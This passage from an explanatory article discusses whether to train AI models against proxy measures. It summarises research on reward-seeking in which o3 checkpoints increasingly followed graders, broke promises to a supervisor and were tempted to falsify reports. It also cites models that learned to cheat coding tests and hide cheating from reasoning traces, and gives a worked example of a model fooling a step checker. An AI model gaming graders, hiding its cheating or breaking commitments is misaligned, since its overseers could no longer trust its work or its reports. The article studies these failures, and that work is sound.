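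The best reply is that the five detectors may miss the same faults. If each misses 20% of faults and their misses are unrelated, all five miss only 0.03% (0.2⁵). If their misses are identical, 20% of faults go undetected, and training can push the model towards those. Developers can't easily find out how much the misses overlap. Besides, all training uses some proxies, but that doesn't mean developers should train on every one they have.

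Supporters of training on proxies mostly accept this last point and would also keep some measures out of training. But they doubt that this alone makes a measure independent. If a held-out judge has the same weaknesses as the training judge, training will make it less reliable even though nobody trained on its scores.

They would also respond to detected faults without penalizing the model. A developer can instead repair the task that allowed cheating, discard the affected samples, or teach the principle that the model broke. Kutasov and colleagues' results on broader training offer some support for the last option. People who want to protect the trace can accept many of these methods, as long as the methods don't change what the model writes in it.

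The risk of concealment also depends on what is rewarded. If a model earns points for passing tests and loses points for admitting in its trace that it cheated, it can maximize its score by cheating without saying so. A reward for readable traces doesn't penalize that admission, so it is less likely to encourage concealment.

The case for training on a measure of filler is fairly strong. A model can produce padding that a phrase counter misses, but a person reading the answer will usually notice it, so a reliable check remains. The case for keeping a measure out of training is stronger for reasoning traces, because the trace may be a reader's only way to learn that the model guessed a step or used an assumption it had identified as false.

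Researchers could test part of this dispute by training models with known faults against one detector, then measuring how often the faults still occur and what share of the remaining faults the other detectors catch. If that share hardly changed, training against one detector would look safer.

### Models that guess what graders want

A held-out measure may fail even if it is independent of everything used in training. A model trained with thousands of graders may have learned to infer what a grader will probably reward, and could do the same for a grader that was never used in training.

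In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this tendency, which they call reward-seeking. The researchers work at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, gives an example in which a user asks for a random odd number, but the model answers 4 after a stray block of data suggests that a grader rewards even numbers.

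Placing such hints in the prompt is an unreliable test because a model may realise it is being tested. One model sided with users because it thought graders would reward that. The researchers instead changed what the model believed by training it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and style guides, that described what graders and other authorities prefer. The documents never showed a model acting on those preferences, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

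In an early version, the documents described only one authority, and this didn't work. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must want it too, and adopted it.

The final method tests whether a model follows graders or users when their preferences conflict. The researchers train one copy of the model on documents in which graders reward a certain style and users prefer the opposite, and a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. If the first copy uses the style much more often than the second, the model is following the graders.

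To validate the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one each to please graders, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. When graders and users disagreed, for example, the version trained to please graders changed its style 81 percentage points more often when the grader's preference changed. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured graders. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, which is plausible because the original model already leaned towards graders. Even so, the method failed to recover one of the three planted preferences on most of the tests.

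They then examined four checkpoints (copies saved during training) of OpenAI's o3, from a run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model followed graders more as training went on. Its choices between the other authorities changed much less.

Next, they compared the honesty of an early checkpoint and a late one. The model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the task only by using it. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke the promise.

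| What the documents said | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Graders reward finishing the task; leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Graders reward honesty; leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

Changing these beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 for the early checkpoint and about 68 for the late one. The late checkpoint's 87% rate was close to its rate before it read any of the documents, so the biggest change came from believing that graders reward honesty. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify a report, gave a similar result.

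Redwood Research also supplied two models that had learned to cheat on coding tests. The one based on gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The one based on Kimi K2.5 shifted by an average of 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to what it thinks graders want. It covers only one training run, though, mostly with short programming tasks, and the checkpoints weren't the version of o3 that OpenAI released. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend. Højmark and colleagues add that if the method shows no effect in a new model, the documents may have failed to change its beliefs.

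LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that Kimi K3 kept referring to a "grader" in biology tasks, even when there wasn't one. This suggests that hiding a test's scoring rules won't stop a model from reasoning about them, though it doesn't prove that the model tailors its answers to a grader.

When graders score reasoning quality, a model could learn that they like signs of careful checking. It might then write "I have verified this result" for any judge, including one that the developer kept out of training. Such claims have less effect on measures that depend on the work itself. Reassuring sentences don't change a proof checker's result, and a reader who has to complete a task with the answer will notice if it doesn't help. Evaluators can also score ordinary conversations, which give the model fewer clues that it is being tested.

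### An example with five measures

Suppose a developer wants a model to write with less padding and better reasoning. The developer trains on three measures and holds out two. Readers compare old and new answers without knowing which is which, and experts check solutions to private problems.

| Measure | Use | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrases per 1,000 words | trained on | 6 | 1 |
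| Rubric judge's average grade | trained on | 62 | 81 |
| Solutions passed by an automatic step checker | trained on | 70% | 88% |
| Readers' choice of the less padded answer | held out | | new answer in 120 of 200 pairs |
| Solutions in which experts find no false step | held out | 140 of 200 | 142 of 200 |

The readers chose the new answer 60% of the time, with a 95% margin of error of about 7 points, so padding has probably fallen. The reasoning has not clearly improved. Before training, both the step checker and the experts rated 70% of solutions sound. After training, the checker rated 88% sound and the experts 71%. The experts' gain of 1 point has a margin of error of about 9, so a small improvement is possible, but not the 18 points measured by the checker. The model has probably learned to write false steps that the checker misses.

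Other results would call for different responses. In every row below, all three trained-on scores have improved.

| Readers find | Experts find | Probable meaning | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| less padding | fewer false steps | Both qualities improved, or the model has learned to please graders in general | Check answers from ordinary use |
| no change | fewer false steps | Reasoning improved, but the model replaced listed phrases with other padding | Mark the new padding and revise the phrase count |
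| less padding | more false steps | The model may be cutting steps it needs | Restore some length and test again |
| more padding | more false steps | The model has learned to exploit the scores | Return to an earlier version and change the reward |

If the held-out results improve but the trained-on scores don't, the readers or experts may have become more lenient, or the new problems may be easier. The developer can check by having them judge old and new outputs on the same problems, mixed together in one blind session.

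The result in the table's top row is the hardest to interpret, because real improvement and a general habit of pleasing graders would both produce it. The developer could collect answers from ordinary use, where few signs point to a test, and have the same readers and experts assess them. If those answers are as good as the test answers, real improvement is the more likely explanation. If they contain more padding and false steps on problems of similar difficulty, the model is probably adjusting its answers to the test.
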